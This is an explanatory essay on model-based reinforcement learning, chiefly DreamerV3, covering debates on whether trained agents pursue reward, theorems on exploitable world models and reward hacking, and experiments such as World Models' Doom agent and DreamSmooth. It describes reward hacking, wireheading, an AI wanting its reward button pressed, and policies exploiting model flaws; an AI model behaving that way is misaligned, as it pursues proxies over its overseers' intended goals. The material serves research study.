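*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay written at the AI safety company Conjecture, distinguishes two kinds of optimizer. A direct optimizer, such as a planner, works out the best response to each new situation as it arises. An amortised optimizer learns a mapping from situations to responses, which takes a lot of compute to train but little to use. In the essay's account, a direct optimizer targets reward, while an amortised one repeats and generalises behaviour that earned reward in the past. The essay associates model-based methods with direct optimization because they typically plan, but Dreamer's actor is amortised even though it learns inside a model.

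A planner and the actor might choose the same action nearly every time in familiar states. They differ in unfamiliar states, where a planner could still compare its options but the actor can only extrapolate from states it encountered in training.

### The switching bandit

Branwen also argues that a model-free method can train a network that itself learns to track reward. The example is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers, where at first the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing.

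REINFORCE can train a simple network, with no inputs and only a choice of bandit arm as output, to choose left nearly every time. If its weights are then frozen and the arms swapped, the network keeps choosing left even though left no longer gives any reward. Branwen agrees that reward isn't this network's target, since it has only learned an action that used to be rewarded.

Resuming training helps, but slowly. If the network chooses left 99% of the time, it will take about 100 plays on average to try the right arm for the first time. In the simplest version of Reinforce, a play that earns 0 produces no update, so failures on the left don't make the network less likely to choose left. After another swap, the process starts again.

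We can replace the simple network with a recurrent one, which has a memory, and give it the history of its rewards and choices. We train it with the same method while the arms keep swapping, then freeze its weights. After the next swap, it pulls the old arm perhaps five times, gets no reward, and abruptly switches to the other arm. Because its weights are frozen, the adjustment comes entirely from its memory.

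The number of failures it tolerates depends on how reliable the arms are. If the good arm always paid, a single failure would reveal a swap. Suppose instead that the good arm pays 80% of the time and the bad arm 20%. A failure is then four times as likely if the arms have swapped. If the odds of a swap were 1 to 500 before the run of failures, then after $n$ failures in a row they are

$$\frac{P(\text{swapped})}{P(\text{not swapped})} = \frac{4^n}{500}$$

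Four failures give odds of 256 to 500, so the old arm is still the better bet. Five give 1,024 to 500, so changing arms is now the best choice. These odds ignore the small chance that the arms swap during the run. Nothing in Reinforce calculates them, but the trained network behaves as if it does. Branwen concludes that whether a trained network pursues reward depends on the network, the training data and the amount of computation, so knowing which algorithm was used isn't enough to tell.

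The example is convincing evidence against any claim that model-free training can produce only fixed habits. But it doesn't show that the recurrent network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because the bandit has no task apart from getting reward. The network also doesn't need a complex internal mechanism, since, as Branwen points out, it could be replaced by a one-line rule that keeps the current arm if the sum of recent rewards is high enough and otherwise switches to the other.

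DreamerV3 would handle the bandit differently, because its encoder doesn't receive the reward. If the machine looked the same whether or not it paid, a frozen DreamerV3 agent couldn't detect a swap and would keep choosing the old arm, as the simple network does. If each payout dropped a visible coin, training would encourage the world model to retain information about recent coins, since they help predict the next one. The actor could then learn in imagined rollouts to use that information to choose the arm more likely to pay.

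In Branwen's example, Reinforce trains the memory itself. In DreamerV3, the memory learns mainly from predicting recorded experience, and the actor's loss doesn't change it. The world model would infer which arm now gives reward, and the actor would only have to act on the result. If somebody then made the bad arm drop coins without giving reward, the frozen agent would follow the coins, a visible sign of reward that had been as informative in training as the reward itself.

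### Byrnes's agent with editable desires

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might resemble the brain, wrote about planning agents before Turner's essay appeared. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes an agent that learns a world model, a predictor of immediate reward, and a value function that estimates longer-term reward. The agent plans by choosing actions that score well on these predictions. It can't use the real reward function to evaluate hypothetical situations, so it learns what is rewarding only from experience.

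Byrnes divides this system into an agent, whose desires are its learned predictions of reward and value, and a "little demon", the learning process that edits those desires. If the agent gives an event 10 points of desire but the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the desire for whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. It follows simple rules, without understanding what the desires mean or why the reward came.

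The whole system tends to maximise reward, but the agent inside it plans to get the things in its world model that it desires, such as food or friendship. The reward signal becomes one of those things only if the world model represents it and the credit-assignment process gives it credit.

Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive from a strong one. An agent with the weak drive wants more reward, other things being equal, but also cares about other things, while an agent with the strong drive wants only reward. Byrnes thinks that nearly all people have at most the weak drive and expects the same of an AI that learns this way, because many parts of the world model would share the credit for each reward.

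Several things affect whether a drive to seek reward appears. Credit may go mainly to events just before an unexpected reward, which makes the reward signal itself less likely to get credit because it arrives at the same time as the reward. Learning may also favour simple sensory cues over abstract ideas such as "my reward signal". In a third effect, which Byrnes calls "finders keepers", whatever predicted the reward first keeps the credit.

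Byrnes's example is a child who learns that candy is rewarding and later learns that certain signals in the brain accompany the same reward. Suppose that the prediction is the sum of a weight for candy and a weight for the brain signal, and that each experience moves the weight of every cue present by a fifth of the error:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + 0.2\,(r - \hat r), \qquad \hat r = w_{\text{candy}} + w_{\text{signal}}$$

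At first the child knows only about candy, so $w_{\text{signal}}$ stays at 0. After 20 pieces of candy, each with a reward of 1, $w_{\text{candy}}$ is about 0.988, which leaves an error of about 0.012. If the child then notices the brain signal too, the two cues share that remaining error and the signal's weight never rises above about 0.006, an effect psychologists call blocking. If the child had known about both from the beginning, each weight would have ended up at 0.5.

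Blocking lasts only while candy and reward occur together. If the child found a way to trigger the brain signal without candy, the predicted reward would be close to 0 and the actual reward would be 1. The large error would restart learning, and this time the signal would get the credit. Similarly, the reward head learned to score C higher even after it had learned that door A was good.

Byrnes also argues that an agent may come to want the immediate cause of its reward. In *Reward button alignment*, programmers connect the reward function to a button on a wall. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI with this reward function to end up generally wanting people to press the button, much as an animal wants more of an addictive drug after a few doses.

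Turner's definition would probably count this AI as a reward optimizer, since it would rather have the button pressed with the task unfinished than finish the task and get no press. Byrnes doesn't call it wireheading, because the AI wants an event in the world. An experimenter could test whether the AI wants the button press or the reward signal by moving the wire from the button to a hidden switch and letting the AI learn about the change without retraining its desires. An AI that wanted the button pressed would still ask for presses, while one that wanted the signal would try to use the switch.

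Dreamer's parts match those in Byrnes's account fairly well. The reward head and critic correspond to the desires, and their training losses to the demon. But Byrnes's agent uses its desires whenever it plans, whereas a Dreamer actor chooses actions at run time without using the reward head or critic.

### A bet about a maze

The closest thing to a direct prediction about Dreamer came from LessWrong user Max H. The background is a maze experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. The trained agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Turner later studied a network trained with cheese near the corner. It found randomly placed cheese in 69% of test mazes.

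Max H conjectured that a policy trained with DreamerV3 would look more like a reward maximiser. Its developers had worked hard to build an algorithm that maximises reward across many tasks, whereas the maze researchers only needed policies good enough to study. Max H expected Dreamer to learn faster and to find the cheese in more than 69% of test mazes. They gave it even odds of exceeding 90% and about a 20% chance of exceeding 99%.

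Turner agreed that Dreamer would learn faster, but still expected it to miss the cheese in some test mazes. A result above 69% wouldn't have especially surprised Turner, but one above 90% would have been somewhat surprising and one above 99% very surprising. Turner made this prediction without studying the algorithm, and said that planning at run time would make the case substantially different. Max H confirmed that Dreamer does no tree search when it acts. Turner found the experiment interesting but doubted it would settle much about language models.

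The disagreement is real but fairly narrow, since both would have accepted a score of 80%. The score alone would also be hard to interpret. In training, the cheese and the corner always go together, so the reward head could learn to predict reward for either. An actor that pursued predicted reward perfectly would still miss the cheese if the reward head had learned to score the corner. Researchers would need to compare the actor's destination with the reward head's output in the test mazes:

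| Reward head gives its highest output at | Actor goes to | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Cheese | The actor could be following either predicted reward or the cheese |
| Cheese | Corner | The actor has a habit that predicted reward doesn't explain |
| Corner | Corner | The actor could be following either predicted reward or a habit |
| Corner | Cheese | The actor follows the cheese against predicted reward |

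The two cases where the actor and the reward head disagree are the most informative. None of the four cases would show a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because the cheese is both the task and the source of observed reward. A test that could show one would need a maze with a second place that gives reward without cheese, and some cheese that gives no reward.

### What each view implies for a Dreamer actor

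Turner, Branwen and Byrnes should agree that changing the reward signal alone would redirect a DreamerV3 agent only through further training, and that if a planner replaced the actor, changing the reward head would affect behaviour immediately.

Part of the dispute is therefore about which system "agent" refers to. The complete training loop tends to raise observed reward, as it did in the door example, so Branwen's claim that reward is the target describes the loop well. Turner is mostly writing about the trained network, which at any moment has only its current tendencies to act. Byrnes explicitly distinguishes the two, as the demon and the agent whose desires it edits.

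The dispute also depends on what "seek" means. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses AIs that pursue whatever makes training reinforce them, including one that seeks the highest return for each action. Such an AI needn't calculate returns before it acts, because most of the reasoning can be cached, provided that its behaviour generalises as though it wanted return. The equivalent for Dreamer would be an actor that behaves as though it wanted high predicted return, since that is what reinforces its actions. Turner's definition doesn't require explicit calculation either, so the actor could count as seeking reward in either sense even though it never uses the reward head when it acts.

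Turner's and Branwen's accounts still differ on how the actor would generalise. Turner's account suggests that it would follow cues that accompanied predicted reward in its imagined rollouts, such as a blue speck or a corner. If the world model overrated a new kind of state that had none of those cues, the actor would probably ignore it. Branwen's account suggests that, with a large enough network and varied enough training, the actor would choose more like a search through the world model. It would then approach the new state because the model overrates it.

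The architecture's limits support Turner's view, at least for DreamerV3. The actor is a small network that makes a single pass for each decision, and *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* suggests that a fixed-length pass without recurrence makes a powerful internal search hard to learn. Dreamer has a recurrent memory, but the actor sends only its chosen action back to it, so it can't store unfinished calculations there between steps. The actor could still estimate predicted reward without searching, as the reward head does.

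Training on more varied tasks would make reward seeking more likely. Redwood Research argues that training may favour a single goal that works in every context because it gets reinforced more often, although several narrower motives could perform just as well. Turner also accepts that a broad set of tasks may strengthen thoughts about reward, because the tasks have reward in common. DreamerV3 learned its 150 or so tasks separately, so each actor could do well with cues specific to one game or robot. An actor trained on all of them at once would benefit more from a general estimate of predicted reward.

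Researchers could test this by training actors on increasingly varied sets of tasks, showing them new states that the world model overrates, and comparing their choices with those of a planner that searches the same model. On Branwen's view, the actor and planner should agree more often as variety increases. If Turner is right, the actor should keep following cues it learned in training where the planner does not. In states that contain those cues, agreement would be weak evidence for Branwen's view, because the actor and the reward head learn from the same latent states and may well make the same mistakes.

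## Theorems on when a wrong model reverses the ranking of policies

Turner and Branwen disagree about how a trained actor would behave in unfamiliar states. It is easier to analyse which policies training inside a world model favours, because that depends on how the model ranks them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) proves that, among all the policies an agent could follow, an imperfect learned model almost always ranks some pair in the wrong order.

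### What makes a model exploitable

Let $T$ be the true dynamics of the environment, $\hat T$ the learned dynamics, and $J_T(\pi)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $T$. The reward function is the same in both cases. The model is exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi') > J_{\hat T}(\pi)$$

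Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for lifting a cup, which it can grasp by the handle or by the rim:

| Success probability | Handle | Rim |
|---|---|---|
| In reality | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| In model 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| In model 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Model 1 is exploitable because training in it favours the rim, so the robot would really succeed 50% of the time instead of 80%. Model 2 has larger errors overall, but it ranks the two grasps correctly, so training in it favours the handle.

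The theorems exclude trivial models, which give every policy the same return, and equivalent models, which rank policies in the same order as their real returns.

### Why some reversal almost always exists

A third grasp, by the base, succeeds 20% of the time. A new model predicts 0.8 for the handle, 0.4 for the rim and 0.2 for the base. Its only error is that its prediction for the rim is 0.1 too low, and it ranks all three grasps in the right order.

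But policies can also choose at random. One that uses the handle 40% of the time and the base 60% succeeds with probability 0.44, both in reality and in the model. Always using the rim succeeds with probability 0.5 in reality but 0.4 in the model. The model therefore ranks the random policy above always using the rim, although the rim is better in reality.

The same argument works in general if a policy may flip a weighted coin at the start of an episode and remember the result. The coin chooses between the best and the worst policy, here handle and base. (If the model and reality had no best or no worst policy in common, they would already rank some pair in opposite orders.) In reality, always using the rim is as good as a mixture that picks handle 50% of the time, but in the model it is only as good as one that picks it 33% of the time. Any mixture between those two percentages produces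 a reversal. A model avoids such reversals only if every policy matches the same mixture in the model as in reality, and then the model is equivalent. So on the set of all non-stationary policies, whose choices can depend on the past, every model that is neither trivial nor equivalent is exploitable.

This argument fails for stationary policies, which use only the current state. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent in a hallway. The agent could flip a coin once to choose an end and then walk there, but under a stationary policy it has to flip again at every step.

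For stationary policies, Bhamidipaty and colleagues use gradients, treating each policy as a point whose coordinates are its action probabilities. At each point, the gradient of the real return is the direction in which that return rises fastest, and the gradient of the predicted return is the same for the model. If the two gradients point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises the real return and lowers the predicted one. Making that change and making its opposite give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order.

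With three grasps, let $p_r$ and $p_b$ be the probabilities of using the rim and the base:

$$J_T = 0.8 - 0.3\,p_r - 0.6\,p_b, \qquad J_{\hat T} = 0.8 - 0.4\,p_r - 0.6\,p_b$$

The gradients of the real and predicted returns, $(-0.3, -0.6)$ and $(-0.4, -0.6)$, point in slightly different directions. Each 0.1 moved to the rim, with 0.06 taken from the base and 0.04 from the handle, raises the real return by 0.006 and lowers the predicted return by 0.004.

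In the remaining case, the gradients point the same way at every policy in some region. With finitely many states and actions, the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. Bhamidipaty and colleagues use this to show that if the gradients point the same way throughout one small region, they do so at all stationary policies, which makes the model equivalent.

Their theorem therefore covers any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning that some policy in the set remains in it after any sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. The set of all stationary policies qualifies, as does the set of policies that nearly always take one particular action in each state. The policies whose return is within some fixed distance of the best also qualify, so an engineer can't avoid reversals just by restricting the choice to good policies.

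The theorem may not apply to an actor network. If the network has fewer weights than there are action probabilities to set, the policies it can represent contain no open subset of the policy space. Reversals are still possible among those policies, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

### The parallel with reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues had already proved a matching result for reward functions. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If its reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though those two are worth more together. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal occurs among the eight possible choices of rooms.

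Allowing random policies also changes this. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 by either measure. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the robot's reward but has a true value of 1, so the robot's reward ranks these two policies in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues prove that on any policy set with an open subset, two non-trivial reward functions that never reverse the order of a pair of policies must rank all policies identically.

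Skalse and colleagues' proof assumes that both reward functions apply to the same dynamics. How often a policy visits a given state then doesn't depend on the reward function, and the policy's return is the sum of its visits weighted by reward. A wrong model changes how often the policy visits each state, so the proof doesn't carry over. The gradient argument works in both cases and gives their theorem as a special case.

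The parallel between reward functions and models does not hold for finite lists of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any such list, some non-trivial reward function ranks the policies differently from the true one without reversing any pair, as the reward for attic and bedroom does. (Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a minor condition that the original theorem omitted.) No such guarantee exists for models. In Bhamidipaty and colleagues' counterexample, the agent starts in either of two states with equal chance and gets a reward of 1 whenever it takes the right action for its current state. The list has three policies: one is always right, one is right in only one of the states, and one is never right. Every possible model ranks them in that order, so no model can give a different ranking that avoids reversing a pair.

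That list is harmless, but restricting an agent to a few policies doesn't rule out exploitation. It can happen with only two policies, as with the handle and the rim in model 1. Bhamidipaty and colleagues know of no simple formula for telling which finite lists are safe.

They also prove that every case of exploitation can be recast as reward hacking. The construction keeps the true dynamics and gives each state and action a reward equal to how much more often the wrongly favoured policy visits it than the better policy does. For model 1, the reward is 1 for using the rim and −1 for using the handle, plus smaller amounts for the outcomes. Nobody would design such a reward, but it wrongly ranks the rim first, as model 1 does, even though the dynamics are now correct.

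The converse is false. In the task with three policies, reversing the sign of the reward would reverse the ranking, but no change to the dynamics could. An error in the model can only affect predictions of where actions lead, while a wrong reward function can assign the wrong reward to any action.

### How far ahead an agent can safely look

Under these definitions, a reversal of 0.004 counts as much as one of 0.4. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls Skalse and colleagues' condition clearly too restrictive, and they concede that it is arguably too strict. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore also define $\varepsilon$-exploitation, which requires one policy to be better by more than $\varepsilon$ in reality and the other to be better by more than $\varepsilon$ in the model.

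Suppose a walking robot earns a reward of 1 per step until it falls. One gait never falls and the other has a 1% chance of falling at each step, but the model swaps these probabilities. The safe gait is worth $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective horizon, and the risky one is worth $1/(1 - 0.99\gamma)$. If $h$ is 11, the two gaits are worth 11 and 10. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, $h$ is about 333 and they are worth about 333 and 77. Choosing the risky gait because of the same 1% error then lowers the return by about 256 instead of 1.

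This is the worst that an error of that size can do. The result behind this is the simulation lemma, which limits how far a model can misjudge a policy's return. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved its sharpest version. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next state, for any state and action. The distributions of real and imagined states then still overlap by at least $(1-\delta)^t$ after $t$ steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reward function is correct, every policy satisfies

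$$|J_T(\pi) - J_{\hat T}(\pi)| \le B, \qquad B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

The original lemma gives $h(h-1)\delta$ instead. With $\delta$ at 0.01 and DreamerV3's horizon, that is about 1,108, although no return can exceed 333.

The safe horizon follows in two steps. If the model and reality disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ each way, adding the two inequalities gives

$$\big[J_T(\pi) - J_{\hat T}(\pi)\big] + \big[J_{\hat T}(\pi') - J_T(\pi')\big] > 2\varepsilon$$

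Neither bracket can exceed $B$, so such a disagreement is impossible when $B \le \varepsilon$. Solving $B = \varepsilon$ for $h$ gives the longest effective horizon at which this is guaranteed:

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this is $(2 + \sqrt{400})/2 = 11$, as in the example of the two gaits. A rougher rule, $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, gives 10. At DreamerV3's horizon, $\delta$ would have to be at most about 1 in 3,000 to rule out reversals larger than a tenth of the maximum return.

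The agent's loss can exceed $\varepsilon$ even when reversals larger than $\varepsilon$ are ruled out, because the model may give a much worse policy a slightly higher return, and the definition doesn't count such cases. Lobel and Parr show that the policy with the highest return in the model has a real return at most $2B$ below that of the best policy. To keep the loss below 1 with $\delta = 0.01$, a designer would therefore set $\varepsilon$ to 0.5, which shortens the horizon from 11 to about 7.8.

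Actual reversals can be far smaller than the bound. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared four pairs of models at a horizon of 10, using policies described by a single number. One pair, with $\delta$ at 0.14, had no reversals, although the bound was 5.58. Of the two exploitable pairs, the one with the larger $\delta$ (0.81) had a maximum reversal of 0.66, and the one with the smaller $\delta$ (0.64) had a maximum of 4.35. The size of the error is a poor guide to the harm unless one also knows which policies the error affects.

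A single error can also make the guarantee useless, because $\delta$ is a maximum over all states and actions. In BorderWorld, the grid whose model predicts a way through the wall, one confident error makes $\delta$ equal to 1 and reduces the safe horizon to $1 + \varepsilon$, however accurate the model is elsewhere. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that improvements have to come from the objective used to train the model, since better analysis can't tighten the bound.

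### Short rollouts that end in a critic

DreamerV3 imagines only 15 steps at a time, but its effective horizon is longer because its critic estimates all the reward after those steps, which could total up to 319. Over the 15 steps alone, a 1% dynamics error can throw off the predicted total reward by at most about 1.0 out of 15, according to Lobel and Parr's version of the bound for fixed-length tasks.

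Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, analysed this combination for a planner that searches $k$ steps ahead and adds a learned value for the final state. Their bound on the planner's loss is a multiple of the following sum, plus a term for imperfect search:

$$\delta R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} t\,\gamma^t \;+\; \gamma^k k\,\delta\,V_{\max} \;+\; \gamma^k \epsilon_v$$

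Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, $V_{\max}$ is the largest value the critic can give, and $\epsilon_v$ is the critic's largest error. If we use DreamerV3's settings and assume $\delta = 0.01$ and rewards of at most 1, the first term is about 1.0. The second is about 48, because the rollout may end in the wrong state and the critic may value that state very differently from the right one. The third is $0.96\,\epsilon_v$. Halving that weight would take a rollout of about 230 steps.

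This bound doesn't apply directly to a Dreamer actor, which is trained and doesn't search, but the actor's training return has the same parts. Shortening the rollout reduces the first two terms and makes the agent rely more on the critic. If the critic learned only from imagined rollouts, it would estimate returns in the model, and its errors could be as large as the long-horizon bound of 256. DreamerV3 also trains the critic on recorded rewards, which can reduce these errors for situations in the buffer. Even perfect dynamics wouldn't remove all the critic's errors, since Sims and colleagues found that critics can go wrong without model error.

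*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) derives a bound for short rollouts that start from recorded states, as Dreamer's do. Under this bound, the best rollout length is zero, which means not using the model at all. The bound assumes that the model gets worse quickly as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. Janner and colleagues measured this and found that models trained on more data lost less accuracy under new policies. If the bound instead uses the model's error on the current policy, and that error is low enough, the best length is greater than zero.

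Longer rollouts can also work better than short ones. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained DreamerV3 agents with 10, 25 and 50 imagined steps. Over 20 matches, the 50-step agent beat the 25-step agent by an average of 3.9 to 2.0 and the 10-step agent by 3.6 to 1.8. That would make sense if the critic was less reliable than the model, though the result comes from only one task.

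### When the agent also learns the reward

The definition of model exploitation and the safe horizon both assume a correct reward function, but Dreamer has to learn one. In the earlier three-door example, the model correctly predicted where each door led and was wrong only about the reward, so its mistake about B was not exploitation in Bhamidipaty and colleagues' sense. Skalse and colleagues' definition applies to the example twice, because B had a higher predicted reward than A but a lower observed reward, and the tampering door C had a higher observed reward than A but did worse on the intended outcome.

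Lobel and Parr's full bound allows an error of up to $\epsilon_R$ in each reward and replaces $h$ in the numerator of the fraction with $(1-\epsilon_R)h$. For $h = 11$ and errors of 0.01 in both dynamics and reward, the bound rises only from 1.0 to 1.1. However, the reward function has to be this accurate in every state, including states that only the model generates.

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) shows why it is a problem to learn a reward function only from real images. In a simple shooting game, hitting the centre of a target earns 20. The model predicts each pixel from a patch around it that is too small to show an approaching bullet, so it generates a garbled explosion that never appears in the real game. Recordings of the game therefore contain no reward for this image, and a reward function could be perfect on every real image and still give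 the garbled one any value. The most useful prediction is 20, because the garbled image stands for a hit.

Talvitie therefore measures the two errors together. The model and the environment run side by side on the same actions, and the error is the difference between the real reward and the reward predicted for the imagined state. A wrong imagined state does no harm if the model predicts the right reward for it. Talvitie's proof covers only deterministic environments and actions chosen without looking at the state, so it doesn't extend to a Dreamer actor. But Dreamer's reward head has the same problem with latent states that no real observation would produce.

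The exploitation theorems also assume that the model and the environment share a finite set of states. Dreamer's latent states contain real-valued memory and exist only inside the agent, so engineers can't find $\delta$ by directly comparing the model's transition probabilities with the environment's.

### From a possible reversal to a trained policy

A reversal between two policies does no harm if training never moves from the better one to the worse one. In the example with three grasps, the model is exploitable, but the handle is the best choice both in the model and in reality. An actor that follows the gradient of the predicted return uses the rim and the base less, which also raises the real return at every step. It would end up with the best real policy.

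The theorem requires only that the two gradients point in different directions, but a small step along the predicted gradient lowers the real return only if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. Skalse and colleagues make no assumptions about the path training takes, and they stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Their definition also counts policies that score badly in training but would be excellent in reality. Missing such a policy is no cause for alarm, since an agent learning to wash dishes, for example, is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

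The theorems also do not show what a policy aims at, because a policy affects its return only through its action probabilities. One actor might have only a habit of digging up lapis while another pursues predicted reward. If both choose each action with the same probability in every state, they have the same return under every model, and the same reversals apply to both.

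## Experiments on policies trained against learned dynamics and learned rewards

The theorems do not establish how often training in a wrong model produces a worse policy, or how much worse that policy is. To find out, researchers have to train a policy on a model's predictions and then test it in the real environment.

### Doom inside a learned model

In *World Models*, the best-known case and one of the oldest, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play a level of the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The agent scores one point for every time step it survives. An episode lasts at most 2,100 steps, or about a minute, and the level counts as solved if the agent averages more than 750 points.

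Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a recurrent network to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent was about to die. They then used the recurrent network in place of the game to train a small policy with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many settings of the policy's 1,088 weights and moves towards the ones that score best. The policy chooses the agent's moves using a weighted sum of the compressed frame and the recurrent network's memory.

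In early experiments, the policy found movements that kept the monsters from firing in some rollouts. When a fireball did start to form, the policy moved in a way that made it disappear. Neither is possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber think such tricks were easier to find because the policy had access to the recurrent network's memory. That memory holds the entire state of the simulated game, so training could find movements that pushed the simulation towards states without fireballs.

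The dynamics were wrong in this experiment, although the reward was correct. The agent earns one point for each step it survives in both the real game and the model's version, but the model predicted survival in situations where a fireball in the real game would have hit the agent.

The recurrent network outputs a probability distribution, and the simulation draws each next frame from it at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draws are. At low temperatures, the simulated game is almost deterministic. At high ones, fireballs move erratically and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures and then ran them in the real game:

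| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

In the first row, where the temperature is 0.1, the simulated monsters never shoot, whatever the agent does, because the model's samples never include the outcomes in which a fireball forms. Almost any policy would score close to 2,100, which makes the model close to trivial in the terms of the exploitation theorems. Training therefore had nothing to select for, and the policy it produced did about as well in the game as random movement. So this row probably isn't a case of exploitation, even though it looks like the most extreme one. The row for 0.5 is similar enough that it may have the same cause, although Ha and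 Schmidhuber describe the effect only for 0.1.

At temperature 1.0, the policy scored 277 points more in the model than in the game. Avoiding fireballs took some skill at this temperature, so tricks that work only in the model are a more plausible explanation for the gap. At 1.15, the policy scored higher in the game (1,092) than in the model (918). Its game score was well above 820, the top score on a public leaderboard at the time.

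At a temperature of 1.15, the model was if anything less realistic, because the real game doesn't have the extra randomness. But a trick that relies on pushing the model's memory into a particular state should fail more often when every frame is noisy, while dodging fireballs still works. At 1.3, the simulated game was so hard that the policy learned less, and its score in the real game fell to 753.

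*AI Finds A Way* (2026) still cites the disappearing fireballs as an example of a policy exploiting a flaw in its world model. Ha and Schmidhuber trained that model once, on random play, and never updated it with episodes played by the policy, a safeguard that DreamerV3 has. A few such episodes would have shown fireballs hitting an agent that was trying to make them vanish. For harder tasks, they recommended repeating the cycle of playing and retraining. A later version of the work, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), gives the usual explanation for such failures, that the policy visits states unlike those in the training data.

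### Rewards that the model misses

Errors in predicted reward can also keep the actor from learning about real rewards. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2024) compared DreamerV3's predicted rewards with the real ones on tasks where the most important rewards are rare, and found that the reward head often failed to predict those rewards.

They trace this to timing. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 when a block first touches a bin, and the camera can't show exactly when that happens. If the reward head is trained to minimise squared error and predicts the reward one step late, it pays twice, once for the reward it missed and once for the reward it predicted at the wrong step. Predicting no reward at all costs only half as much:

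$$\text{one step late: } (1-0)^2 + (0-1)^2 = 2 \qquad\qquad \text{no reward: } (1-0)^2 = 1$$

DreamerV3 uses a different loss, but Lee and colleagues found the same problem with that loss and with two common alternatives.

The reward head's errors visibly affected behaviour. In one task, a simulated robot at a desk had to push a block into a bin, push another block off the table and press a button, in that order, with a large reward for each step. The reward head didn't reliably detect when the second step was done, and the policy got stuck after learning the first. In another task, a wheel loader had to tip rocks into a truck. The reward head missed the rewards for successful dumping, and the policy often dropped the rocks outside the truck.

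The proposed fix takes one extra line of code. Before storing an episode, the agent spreads each reward over the neighbouring time steps while keeping the total the same. If the reward of 1 becomes three rewards of 1/3, a prediction that is one step late is wrong by 1/3 at only two steps. Its squared error is 2/9, compared with 3/9 for predicting no reward, so an approximate prediction is now better than none.

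With this change, DreamerV3 performed much better on the desk and wheel-loader tasks, and on a third task where a robot hand rotates a block. Fixes based on other explanations for the missing rewards helped less. Making the reward head larger had almost no effect. Training more often on sequences that contained rare rewards helped on the desk task, but the agent still learned more slowly than with smoothing.

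In these experiments, the reward head predicted too little reward for what the agent had achieved. The model in the earlier example also underrated door D, but that error lasted because the agent rarely opened the door. The desk robot's recordings did contain the rewards, and the reward head failed to reproduce them, so collecting more of the same data wouldn't necessarily help.

Lee and colleagues describe a version of DreamerV3 whose critic learns only from predicted rewards, so a reward that the reward head missed could not influence the actor. DreamerV3's extra critic training on recorded rewards would allow it to.

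In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, smoothing improved the predictions for 15 of 19 kinds of reward, but the agent scored lower than plain DreamerV3 with two of the three smoothing methods. Those two methods spread rewards to earlier steps as well as later ones, so the reward head has to predict a reward before the agent has earned it. Lee and colleagues believe this produced more false positives. An actor could then collect predicted reward in imagination for almost finishing a task.

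### Rewards for unfinished tasks

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) directly studied false positives in rewards from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the internet. The model received video frames of a simulated robot and a description of the task, and output 1 if it classified the task as complete and 0 otherwise. The policy was trained in the ordinary simulator rather than a learned model, so the dynamics were correct and only the reward could be wrong.

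In the clearest example, the robot had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The researchers used the vision-language model to assign a reward at every time step and trained the policy on those rewards alone. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose, but the robot never completed the task.

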